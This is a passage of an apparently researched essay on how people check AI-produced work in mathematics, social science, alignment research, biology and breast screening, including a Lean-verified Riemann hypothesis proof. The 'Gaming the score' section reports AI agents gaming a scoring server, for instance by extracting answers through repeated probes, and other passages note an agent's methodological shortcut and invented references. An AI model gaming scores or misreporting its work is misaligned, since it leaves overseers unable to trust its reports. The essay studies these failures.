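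The work was divided the same way for Erdős Problem 728, whose proof is in Lean. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) presents it as the first Erdős problem that AI solved by itself with no earlier solution known. Lean's kernel could check the proof, but the published problem was vague, so people had to decide which reading to accept. They also had to establish that no human had supplied the key idea, and to search for earlier solutions. Feng and colleagues add that the argument appears to follow earlier work by Carl Pomerance.

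Nobody graded the 488 answers that Aletheia's own check rejected, so the number of good answers among them is unknown. Feng and colleagues also do not report how many hours people spent, which a university would need to know before repeating the exercise.

### People who verify and rewrite

In two cases from later in 2026, mathematicians worked through one promising argument instead of sorting hundreds. On 20 May, OpenAI announced, in a post that *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites, that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the argument and presented it in a companion paper. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song did similar work on an AI-generated method for finding minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network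 using links with the lowest total weight.

Rewriting a proof is a more demanding check than reading it. A reader can accept a step because it sounds right, but someone who has to explain the step in her own words soon discovers whether she knows why it holds. She can also introduce mistakes, because she is changing the proof rather than only accepting or rejecting it. Neither case includes a count of the errors the rewriters found or made, so neither gives a detection rate. The Aletheia team also rewrote its published solutions, correcting minor inaccuracies without changing the core logic.

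Prose proofs from strong AI systems still contain errors. Three of OpenAI's October papers, all without Lean code, have been withdrawn because of a sign error. The other papers may also contain errors that no one has read closely enough to find.

The style of AI-written proofs makes them harder to read. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, complains that they often dwell on trivialities and hurry through the new idea. Human authors tend to leave signs of difficulty, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, that help readers see where to slow down. When every step looks equally easy, a checker with limited time may spend it on the wrong ones.

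### People who guide

Carlo Pagano, one of the mathematicians on the Aletheia study, had a different role in December 2026, when he guided AI to a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. The conjecture predicts statistical patterns in number theory. Pagano's guidance was a suggestion, like Ana's when she told her agent to number the orders.

Whether AI needs such help depends heavily on when the work was done. When the company Math Inc. translated the prime number theorem into Lean in September 2025, people had to give the AI further guidance whenever it got stuck, and Hales calls the result only a "quasi-autoformalization" for that reason. He does not qualify the far larger translation of Fermat's Last Theorem a year later in this way. However, hints may still help AI find new proofs after they stop helping it translate known ones.

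People can also extend a machine's results. Aletheia solved Erdős problem 1051 by itself, and mathematicians then worked with it and Gemini Deep Think to generalise the solution in a research paper. Their guidance produced a more interesting theorem, which is a different benefit from making an existing answer more reliable.

None of these cases shows what the AI would have done without human guidance. Testing that would take the kind of experiment described earlier, in which an agent retries failed problems with and without hints. Published cases are also selected successes, because failed attempts are unlikely to appear in a journal, even if most guided attempts fail. Tao points out that companies announce successes and keep failures quiet, and often do not disclose the number of attempts, the computing cost or the amount of human help.

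*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating the community's list of AI results on Erdős problems as a series of comparable trials, because some entries rest on expert review, some on a check by a proof assistant's kernel, and some on the authors' own accounts of their methods.

The Aletheia study is more informative than most because it reports all 700 problems. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute research problems they have solved but never posted online, is also more informative than most. Tao describes its second batch, which tested four AI systems on ten problems, using models available to the public on 28 May 2026. For seven of the ten, expert referees judged at least one system's solution essentially flawless or in need of only minor revision. A user would need a good filter to get the same result, because someone with four conflicting answers and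 no referee would not know which to believe.

### The Riemann hypothesis, with a computer as checker

The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and it equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, as well as at other points in the complex plane. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all these other zeros lie on a single line, where the real part is 1/2. If true, this would give the tightest possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

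On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude, without an accompanying paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the release consisted of 175,187 files of uncommented Lean code, and that a prose draft had passed 250,000 pages before Alpöge decided not to publish it.

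By his own account, Alpöge led Claude towards combining two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and Claude then went far ahead of him. Maier reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea and admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument. In the number theory blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026) attributes the result to some mixture of Alpöge's skill in directing AI and his access to better models and more computing power, but cannot say how much each contributed.

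So neither the man who guided the proof nor any referee could vouch for every step. Reading the 17 million lines at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 working days. People instead read the statement of the theorem and ran programs on everything else. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day after the release, gives the first four checks in the table. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the last.

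| What people checked | How they did it | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The statement | Experts in Lean and number theory vetted Mathlib's definition | A theorem that only resembles the hypothesis |
| Compilation | Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof | Missing or broken parts |
| The match | Two programs compared the proved theorem with a separate file that used only Mathlib | Code that quietly changes what a term means |
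| The proof | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers tested the export | An invalid step, or a bug in one checker |
| The axioms | Lean listed everything the theorem takes for granted | A hidden assumption |

The fourth check used an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Two of the checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory, on which most of mathematics rests. Rubinstein found that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results on which Alpöge's theorems depend. The Riemann hypothesis is proved.

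The check on the statement deserves the most attention, since no program could do it. It is unusually strong here because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have tailored it to Alpöge's argument. The project also proved a classical theorem about prime numbers in the same framework, where a faulty definition would likely have caused trouble.

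In a further test, volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with older Lean code and derived Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors already known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. If the formal statement had been too weak, this derivation should have failed. Deriving known consequences is a practical way to test any formal statement, and it could help with long ones that people are reluctant to read.

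Alpöge also proved a generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* notes that the formal statements for these functions are part of the release, so they lack the history of Mathlib's line about the zeta function. It goes through them clause by clause. Two of the statements require the real part to be strictly greater than zero, which excludes real zeros at exactly zero. This exclusion is proper because the hypothesis does not concern those points, but someone still had to know the mathematics to see that.

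### When the machine checks the person

On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that aimed to prove the same generalised hypothesis without AI. Torres reports that Brian Conrad, another specialist, had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models.

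*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) recounts how about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the argument rested on one step equivalent to the hypothesis. Comparing the two proofs gives only weak evidence about human reading, because nobody has published what Conrad had found by then, and ninety people with agents could do far more work than one reader.

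The case shows how the roles can be reversed, as when a model critiques computer code and a person confirms the critiques. In mathematics, Lean can also settle many of the disputes.

### What people can still add to a verified proof

Once independent kernels have accepted a proof and experts have approved its statement, rereading the steps adds almost nothing to its reliability. A referee who rejected Alpöge's theorem because one line looked wrong would almost certainly be mistaken. She would do more good by checking the statement, the axioms, and any prose that goes with the code.

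A proof can also be reliable before people understand it. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "We don't even know why the theorem is true". People immediately began trying to find out. Working with Claude, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic cut the code from 17 million lines to about 300,000. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help produce a 265-page guide, which reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen assumptions in classical language but proves none of them outright. In early December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that still lacks one arithmetic estimate.

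For now, the accounts of the proof that people can read are less complete than the Lean code, which nobody can read. Mathematicians should rely on the Lean code to be certain of the result, and read Rubinstein or Holtz to learn from it. Errors in these accounts would not endanger the theorem, but they could mislead anyone who tries to build on its ideas, so human checking of the accounts is as useful as ever.

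### Tao on digesting proofs

Tao thinks this kind of work should now get more of the credit. He argues that solving as many open problems as possible is a naive goal for mathematicians. It rewards wrong solutions, so somebody has to verify the proofs. Verified proofs may be unintelligible, so somebody has to explain them. Other mathematicians must then absorb the result into their own work, and finally it should reach the textbooks in its best form, which is seldom that of the first proof. He calls the later stages "proof digestion".

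These goals used to advance together. Someone who spent years on a hard problem usually came to understand it, trained students and left methods that others could use. Solving problems was therefore a fair measure of overall progress. Tao worries about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good when people make it their target. AI can now produce solutions without the understanding that used to come with them, and companies have a financial reason to pursue results they can advertise.

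Tao expects proofs to go from scarce to abundant, creating backlogs first in verification, then in explanation, and then in review by volunteer referees. Lean relieves only the first backlog. Tao would let journals use AI to reject submissions with poor exposition or missing credits, but he does not think AI can replace human referees, because part of what they provide is acceptance by other mathematicians.

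His rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it. He also considers a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even after formal verification. Alpöge's proof was incomplete by that standard when he released it, although nobody has grounds to doubt the theorem.

This is a reasonable rule for what counts as finished mathematics, but applying it to publication would delay useful results. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, as Maier notes, and a correct proof would make them theorems even if nobody could lecture on it. Holding the proof back until someone could explain it would also have kept Sernau, Rubinstein and Holtz from starting. A registry of verified but unexplained theorems, separate from the journals, would avoid most of this delay. Tao himself has helped set one up, called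 Palomar, which accepts results in Lean and aims to make clear what each one actually proves.

Tao's argument also bears on reliability, though he does not pursue this. People could catch the 50 problems Aletheia misread because they knew what Erdős meant to ask. If mathematicians stopped digesting new theorems, fewer of them would be able to tell whether a formal statement in a young field matches its intended meaning. Lean would still accept proofs, but mistakes in the statements would be harder to notice.

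### Braverman on choosing what matters

In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman (2026) argues that deciding which questions deserve attention has become a central part of a mathematician's job. In the past, he says, mathematicians could judge a result's value by whether it broke a notoriously hard barrier, but machines can now clear such barriers on demand.

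Critics may call this moving the goalposts, and Braverman accepts the charge. Most theorems have no direct practical use, so their importance comes from the value people give them. He compares a proof to gold. If someone discovered how to make gold cheaply, its price would collapse within hours, and nobody would accuse the appraisers of cheating. He allows that AI can help to explore and evaluate questions, and may propose good ones, but he claims that a machine cannot decide what matters to people, however able it becomes.

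Better proofs don't remove the need for people to choose which problems are worth solving, but this choice isn't a form of checking, because choosing a dull problem doesn't make the answer less reliable. The case for human choice is strongest in pure mathematics. When a theorem has an outside purpose, such as showing that a code is secure, that purpose already determines much of what matters, and an AI system might judge better than a person which theorem would serve it.

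Braverman also has a practical reason for keeping many people in mathematics. He argues that society will need people with mathematical training to stay in charge of machines that do most of the intellectual work, and that nobody can stay in charge by deferring blindly to the machines' output. This resembles the case for paying staff to practise a skill that an automated checker has made less valuable. The training would have to include writing proofs, because people who only read finished ones may not learn to recognise a statement that claims too little.

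## Cases from empirical science, where no computer can certify the result

Mathematicians can have Lean check the steps of a formal proof, but no program can certify claims about the world in the same way. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, notes that science outside mathematics has no formal proof obligation. To check a claim, a reader has to trace it back through its evidence, methods and assumptions.

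Suppose an AI system analyses survey data and reports that a health insurance scheme for Chinese villagers reduced inflammation. The data may be wrong, for example because the system put some insured villagers in the uninsured group. The method may be wrong because it compares villagers with city dwellers, whose health was already changing at a different pace. The interpretation may be wrong because the system calls a difference significant when the calculation does not support that.

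A reviewer with the data and the code can find many such faults. Even if she finds none, the claim may be false, because insured and uninsured villagers may differ in a way the survey didn't record. Settling the question could take an experiment in which researchers offer insurance to randomly chosen villages and wait years for the results.

Experimental results need interpreting too. In their survey of research agents, Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reported making dozens of inorganic compounds. Other scientists later questioned how it had identified what it made.

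### Social science with three human gates

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tests whether human decisions make AI-run social science more reliable. Its system, HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), turns a dataset into a draft economics paper. Eight agents list the available variables, profile the data, propose research questions, build the sample, assess the method, estimate the effect, write the paper and review it. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, does the reasoning, while fixed code builds the sample and calculates the estimates.

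A person chooses the research question before any results exist, approves the method before she sees the final estimates, and decides at the end whether to release the paper. This order stops her from picking a question or a method because she likes the answer it gives.

*HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) tested an earlier version, which had no gate for the method, in 14 runs. When the model received a full description of the dataset, 87 per cent of its proposed questions were feasible, compared with 41 per cent when it received only the dataset's name and the general subject. That improvement came entirely from software, since nobody had yet chosen among the questions.

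The later study compared HLER with a setup where the same model also wrote the code for the data and the estimates, and no person approved anything. Each setup ran 25 times on each of four datasets.

| | HLER | No gates, no fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible question | 83% | 37% |
| Credible method for establishing a cause | 65% | 31% |
| Text consistent with the results | 78% | 29% |
| Counted as a failure | 16% | 72% |

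Three experts in economics or quantitative social science graded every run without being told which arrangement had produced it, and the majority decided. Their agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The blinding was imperfect because only HLER runs could end with a person's refusal, so a grader who saw a refusal could tell the run was from HLER.

The 16 per cent also depends on a generous rule, under which Zhu and colleagues counted a run as successful "containment" if a person refused to release the paper because of a flaw. So 35 per cent of HLER runs could lack a credible method while only 16 per cent counted as failures. At least 19 of the 100 runs must therefore have ended in refusal, and about a fifth or more of the papers that people released had a critical defect.

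That is still far better than 72 per cent. But someone who rejected every paper would have had no failures under this rule, and the study doesn't report how many sound papers people rejected. It also didn't record how long they spent at each gate, so we can't tell how much human time the improvement took. The AI's part of the work cost only about a dollar and took 20 to 25 minutes per run.

### How much of the gain came from people

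The fall from 72 to 16 per cent reflects the combined effect of the gates and the fixed code. A further 80 runs on two of the datasets separated their effects. The table shows the failure rates, each from 20 runs.

| | Human gates | No gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Model writes its own code | 45% | 70% |

Fixed code alone cut failures by 35 percentage points, and the gates alone cut them by 25. Adding people to a system that already had fixed code reduced failures from seven in 20 runs to four in 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

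Zhu and colleagues cautiously suggest that gates and fixed code reinforce each other, but their figures indicate the opposite. The gates lowered the failure rate by 25 percentage points when the model wrote its own code and by only 15 when the code was fixed, as one would expect if gates and fixed code caught some of the same faults. It is also unclear why fixed code helped so much, since in the larger experiment data handling was the main fault in only one of the 72 failed runs without fixed code.

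One run shows how fixed code, model review and a human decision can work together. The system tried to measure the effect of China's rural insurance scheme on inflammation by comparing villagers with city dwellers. This method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the scheme, but a test in the fixed code showed that the trends had already diverged before the scheme began. The model's early drafts played this down, while its later reviews treated it as a serious defect. The person at the last gate refused to release the paper because of the test result, which saved her from having to discover the flaw herself.

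The gain was largest on the least familiar data, a population register from Qing-dynasty China. Failures fell from 88 to 16 per cent on the register, and from 64–72 per cent to 12–20 per cent on three modern health surveys. A search of the medical database PubMed found two results for the register and between 5,175 and 18,601 for each survey, so the AI's training data probably contained little about the register. A model in the paper predicts this pattern because more of an AI's unaided work falls below an acceptable standard when the material is unfamiliar, which leaves more runs that the gates and fixed code can raise to that standard.

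The evidence for it is only suggestive. With 25 runs per arrangement, the register's larger gain could be due to chance. Among the three modern surveys, the least-cited one had the smallest gain. The 80 extra runs did not include the register, so they cannot show whether people or fixed code produced its gain.

Of the 16 failures that remained under HLER, five were mainly due to a weak method for establishing a cause, four to an infeasible question, three to a mismatch between results and text, and one to data handling. The other three had invented references or evidence, down from 21 without the gates and fixed code. A person had approved all three papers, although a library search can expose an invented reference in minutes.

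The experiment is good evidence that the whole arrangement produces fewer defective papers with this model. It cannot show that the remaining papers are right, because the graders judged whether each method was credible and nobody collected new data to test the conclusions.

### Nine agents and a score

A research problem with a numerical score doesn't need graders. In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which its AI did alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. The AI worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

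Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

The student's best possible score is its score when it learns from correct answers instead of the teacher's. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, and the student scores 75 per cent with the teacher's answers and 80 per cent with correct ones, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

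Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23 on a task about which chatbot answers people prefer. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. The agents devised and tested their own methods and shared findings on a forum. They worked a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people, who were adapting existing methods and had much less working time.

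The experiment also provides rare evidence on how much human suggestions help. The researchers gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents without these directions soon converged on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score, or somewhat under 0.7. With only one team of nine in each condition, luck may explain part of the difference between agents with and without directions. A fixed workflow of proposing, planning and then coding slowed the agents down, so more guidance was not always better.

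### Gaming the score

The agents could submit unlimited answers to a scoring server, and they found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem.

- On mathematics questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct. It had the student choose that answer and ignored the teacher.
- On programming questions, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also grouped programs by the AI model that had written them, because some models were right more often.
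- Agents extracted correct answers from the server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose.
- In an extreme case, an agent trained many versions of a model that differed only in their random starting points, kept the one that scored best, and used it to train the next generation.

When a model is selected for having the highest test score, part of that score is likely to be luck. If 100 models guess at random on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the best will typically get about 54 per cent right, but would fall back to about 50 per cent on a new test. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring let the agents tune against their test set, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

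The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and each time they closed a loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic reports that people detected and disqualified the gamed entries, and concludes that automated research needs human inspection of both results and methods. This is good evidence that inspection catches some cheating that raises scores, but the detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many tricks the inspectors missed.

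### What only another test could show

The researchers could understand the agents' methods, and verifying them took far less time than inventing them would have. But a method that is legitimate and easy to follow can still fail in other settings.

The team therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics, but its programming results were worse than the teacher's. It relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker for programs. An expert might have predicted this by reading the method, but the team learned it by running the test.

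A harder test tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with the systems Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. The method improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the range of chance. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' "most effective" method, but according to the technical account it had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, where the best method scored 0.97. Neither account reports a production test of the best method, so it is unknown whether that method would work in production.

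The method may have failed because it needs the student to have clear preferences of its own between two answers, and on the commercial data those preferences were too weak to correct the teacher's mistakes. The team had tried only one simple way of measuring these preferences, so a better one might make the method work.

Even a second test can be too similar to the first to expose a flawed method. The researchers had set aside questions that were harder or came from different sources to catch methods that exploited quirks in the data, but methods that did so still passed on mathematics and programming. The researchers now recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

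Anthropic chose this problem because it has an objective score, which most alignment problems lack. The experiment shows what agents and inspectors can do when a computer can grade each attempt, but it gives little evidence about research where people have to decide what counts as success.

### Inside a biology laboratory

Fieldwork can show how people check an agent's work when the problem wouldn't show in a score or a finished paper. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, Data & Society, July 2026) describes a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. Passi and Singh divide oversight into auditing the work afterwards, monitoring it live, and steering the agent before it starts.

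In one audit, the lead researcher called an AI agent's result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The laboratory had filmed fruit flies while a small light switched on and off, and asked the agent to compare their average speed in the two conditions. The correct procedure is to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group. The agent's answer passed an automatic check because it fell within the accepted range. When the researchers examined the steps, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at about the average speed.

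The error matters because the next group's best-recorded fly may be unusually fast. Checking one answer cannot distinguish a sound method from one that happened to give the right result. Running the agent on several groups of flies might have exposed the shortcut without anyone reading the steps, which can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

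As an example of monitoring, the lead researcher explained how he would check an analysis of fly walking. The agent must label each video frame according to whether a leg is on the ground or swinging through the air. A fly's left and right legs alternate, so a plot of their positions should show two waves, one rising as the other falls. A biologist can see at a glance if this pattern is missing, which would mean that something went wrong before the labelling started.

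The plot would still look plausible after a subtler mistake. Python numbers the items in a list from 0 and MATLAB numbers them from 1, so an agent that carelessly moves data between them can shift every label by one frame. A short clip that a person had carefully labeled by hand could reveal the shift, because the agent's labels would be wrong each time a leg lifted or landed.

The laboratory's researchers examined the agents' results and records after each run instead of watching the agents continuously, so this example is limited evidence about live monitoring. It shows what a useful warning sign looks like, but not whether a busy scientist would notice it in time.

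Another difficulty was how much to steer the agent. A sparse prompt gave it only the goal, the data and the desired output, while a full prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. The supervisor worried that a full prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the task, so that the agent would get credit for a method people had supplied. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt, but the full prompt cost more to run. Supplying the method is an advantage for a laboratory that only wants a reliable analysis, but a problem when the aim is to learn what the agent can do alone.

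Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing, and have enough control over it. For example, a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. They want the companies that build and deploy agents to provide these conditions instead of leaving users to take the blame.

They also state that human oversight will always be necessary because agents will always fail sometimes, but that does not follow. Oversight adds reliability only if a person corrects more errors than she introduces, and detailed accounts of a few tasks cannot show how often she does. The fieldwork does show that a correct answer can hide a faulty procedure, and that people who know the field can recognise the fault when they look at the steps.

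### Testing the reviewers

Ding and colleagues argue that human review is itself a stage of verification, so someone must establish its reliability too. If the record shows only that a scientist approved a result, nobody can tell whether she examined it for an hour or just clicked a button. The reviewer must also see the right part of the work. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wang and Wang in which a coding agent never fully completed its task when people commented only on its visible output. Progress resumed when the feedback also drew on the code.

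Their ranking of checks runs from formal proof, through executable tests and physical experiments, down to a model's opinion of its own work. Expert human judgement comes sixth of eight. The order reflects how well passing a check guarantees that a result is true and how hard the check is to game. The ranking is based on reasoning rather than measurement, and a careful expert may well do better than a poor test.

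Zhu and colleagues could measure the detection and false-alarm rates of HLER's gatekeepers by sending them a mix of papers with planted flaws and papers whose conclusions later experiments had confirmed. The planted flaws would have to resemble the AI's real ones, including weak causal methods, the most common flaw to get past the gates.

### Hypotheses waiting for a test

The number of experiments scientists can run limits how many claims they can settle when only an experiment can settle them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed more than 600 scientists in *AI in Science* (September 2026). The scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. They estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time into more research. They also wanted more help verifying AI output.

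Hall's news report on the survey, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that AI is helping less in the laboratory. By contrast, *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) says that automatic verification in languages such as Lean removes a critical bottleneck in theoretical computer science. It also suggests that, where the risk is acceptable, some laboratories could offer experiments as services that an AI system orders through a program. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and research funders.

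The survey measures scientists' perceptions, not the number or quality of the hypotheses waiting, and it cannot show that AI caused the backlogs to grow. Many of its authors work for Google, which sells AI. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of usage records from 1,819 academic scientists, found that they followed up on ChatGPT's output after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request required more expertise. A follow-up could be a request for clarification, checking or revision. The records cannot show how often scientists checked an answer elsewhere, or whether they caught any errors.

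When tests are scarce, even an unreliable reviewer can be valuable. Suppose a laboratory has 100 hypotheses, ten of them true, and can test only ten. If it chooses at random, it will confirm one true hypothesis on average. Suppose instead that a scientist first reads them all and approves 80 per cent of the true ones and 20 per cent of the false ones. She approves eight true and 18 false hypotheses, and testing ten of those 26 will confirm about three. The experiments expose the false hypotheses she let through, but her mistake goes uncorrected when she rejects a true one, because it is never tested.

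If AI then supplied 900 more hypotheses of the same quality, the laboratory would still confirm about three, and she would have ten times as much to read. The laboratory would confirm more only if she could pick out the most promising hypotheses or if it could run more experiments.

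## Trials and patient records from medicine

A breast-screening programme, like a laboratory with too many hypotheses, has more images than its experts can study closely, and nearly all of them show healthy women. But medical researchers eventually learn whether most of these women had cancer. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious finding is cancer, and many of the cancers that radiologists miss cause symptoms before the next screening. Hospital trials can therefore measure how well humans and machines check real cases, and can include more cases than any laboratory experiment.

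### Who gets a second reader

European breast screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. A Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether AI could select the mammograms that need a second radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading without AI or to reading supported by Transpara, a commercial AI system.

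*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes an AI system that gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7 per cent of the total. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the image unaided and then turned on marks showing where the AI suspected cancer. The AI also flagged roughly the riskiest 1 per cent, and radiologists were told to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

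The first four rows of results below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the last three from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
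| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women without cancer recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44 per cent fewer readings, the same reduction that Lång and colleagues had reported after the first 80,000 women. Nobody measured the time saved, but Lång and colleagues estimate that, at 50 mammograms an hour, it was 4.6 months of one radiologist's work for those 80,000 women.

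Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial was mainly designed to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and it narrowly did.

Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found at a later screening or never. Finding a cancer early can save a woman's life, but she is treated needlessly if it would never have harmed her. It is fairly reassuring that 53 of the extra 76 were invasive and that the least aggressive kind of early growth was equally common in both groups. But as *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

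### Putting attention where the cancers are

The interim results show how so many readings could go without any loss of detection.

| AI risk score | Women | Radiologists per image | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

Lång and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that a second reader finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, or one for every 2,300 second readings. The risk score removed most of the second readings where they were least likely to find cancer. This is escalation, the passing of selected cases to a person, except that one radiologist read every woman's images and the score determined whether a second would too. The trial therefore tests how to allocate human attention, not whether images need it at all.

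The trial shows that radiologists with AI did better than radiologists alone, which is augmentation. It cannot show complementarity, which would require them to do better than the AI alone as well, because it had no group whose mammograms only the AI read. It also cannot separate the effects of the risk scores, the marks and the single reading, because the AI group got all three. Removing second readings is unlikely to reveal more cancers, so the gain in detection probably came from the scores and marks.

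Radiologists often overruled the AI, recalling only 39 per cent of the 655 women in its highest-risk group. If they had always followed the AI, they would have recalled about 400 more women than the 1,110 they did. The published results do not show how many of those 400 had cancer, so the number of harmful overrides is unknown.

In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone performed on par with two radiologists, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* ran an AI system on 249,402 past Danish screenings, set to be about as specific as the first radiologist to read each image. Of 2,033 cancers, the AI detected 1,273 and the first readers 1,291, but the AI detected 117 of the cancers that had appeared between screenings and the first readers only 39. The AI and the radiologists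 missed different cancers, so using both could outperform using either alone. The figures exaggerate the difference, because a cancer that appears between screenings is by definition one that the radiologists' programme missed.

Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the risk scores to bias their decisions. They expected a high score to make radiologists more willing to recall a woman and a low score to make them less willing, much as people in the luggage-search experiments became less willing to report a target when targets were rare. This bias is appropriate if the scores are accurate, and false alarms did not increase. But a radiologist who sees a score of 3 may overlook the rare cancer in that group. Lång and colleagues also warn that reliance on the AI could grow over time, and the trial enrolled women for only 20 months.

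### A prompt to look again

Germany's breast cancer screening programme kept two radiologists for every image and used AI to check their assessments. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a study of this arrangement that covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023.

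The AI tagged 57 per cent of the mammograms as normal. It also had a "safety net", which showed an alert only when a radiologist had judged an image normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could keep or change the verdict. The AI was thus checking an opinion the radiologist had already formed.

Radiologists saw the AI's alert for 2,233 women and changed their verdict for 1,077, of whom 204 had cancer. That is one cancer for every 11 alerts, compared with one for every 160 women screened. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, which is probably too strong, because another radiologist also read each image, in most cases without the AI, and may have caught some of them. It will take years of follow-up to establish the outcomes for the 1,156 women whose alerts radiologists rejected.

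PRAIM was four times the size of the Swedish trial, but it is weaker evidence because the radiologists chose image by image whether to use the AI software. Some used it for the mammograms tagged normal and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI software lacked a useful zoom function. The AI group therefore contained easier images, and the researchers had to change their planned analysis to correct for this.

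| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
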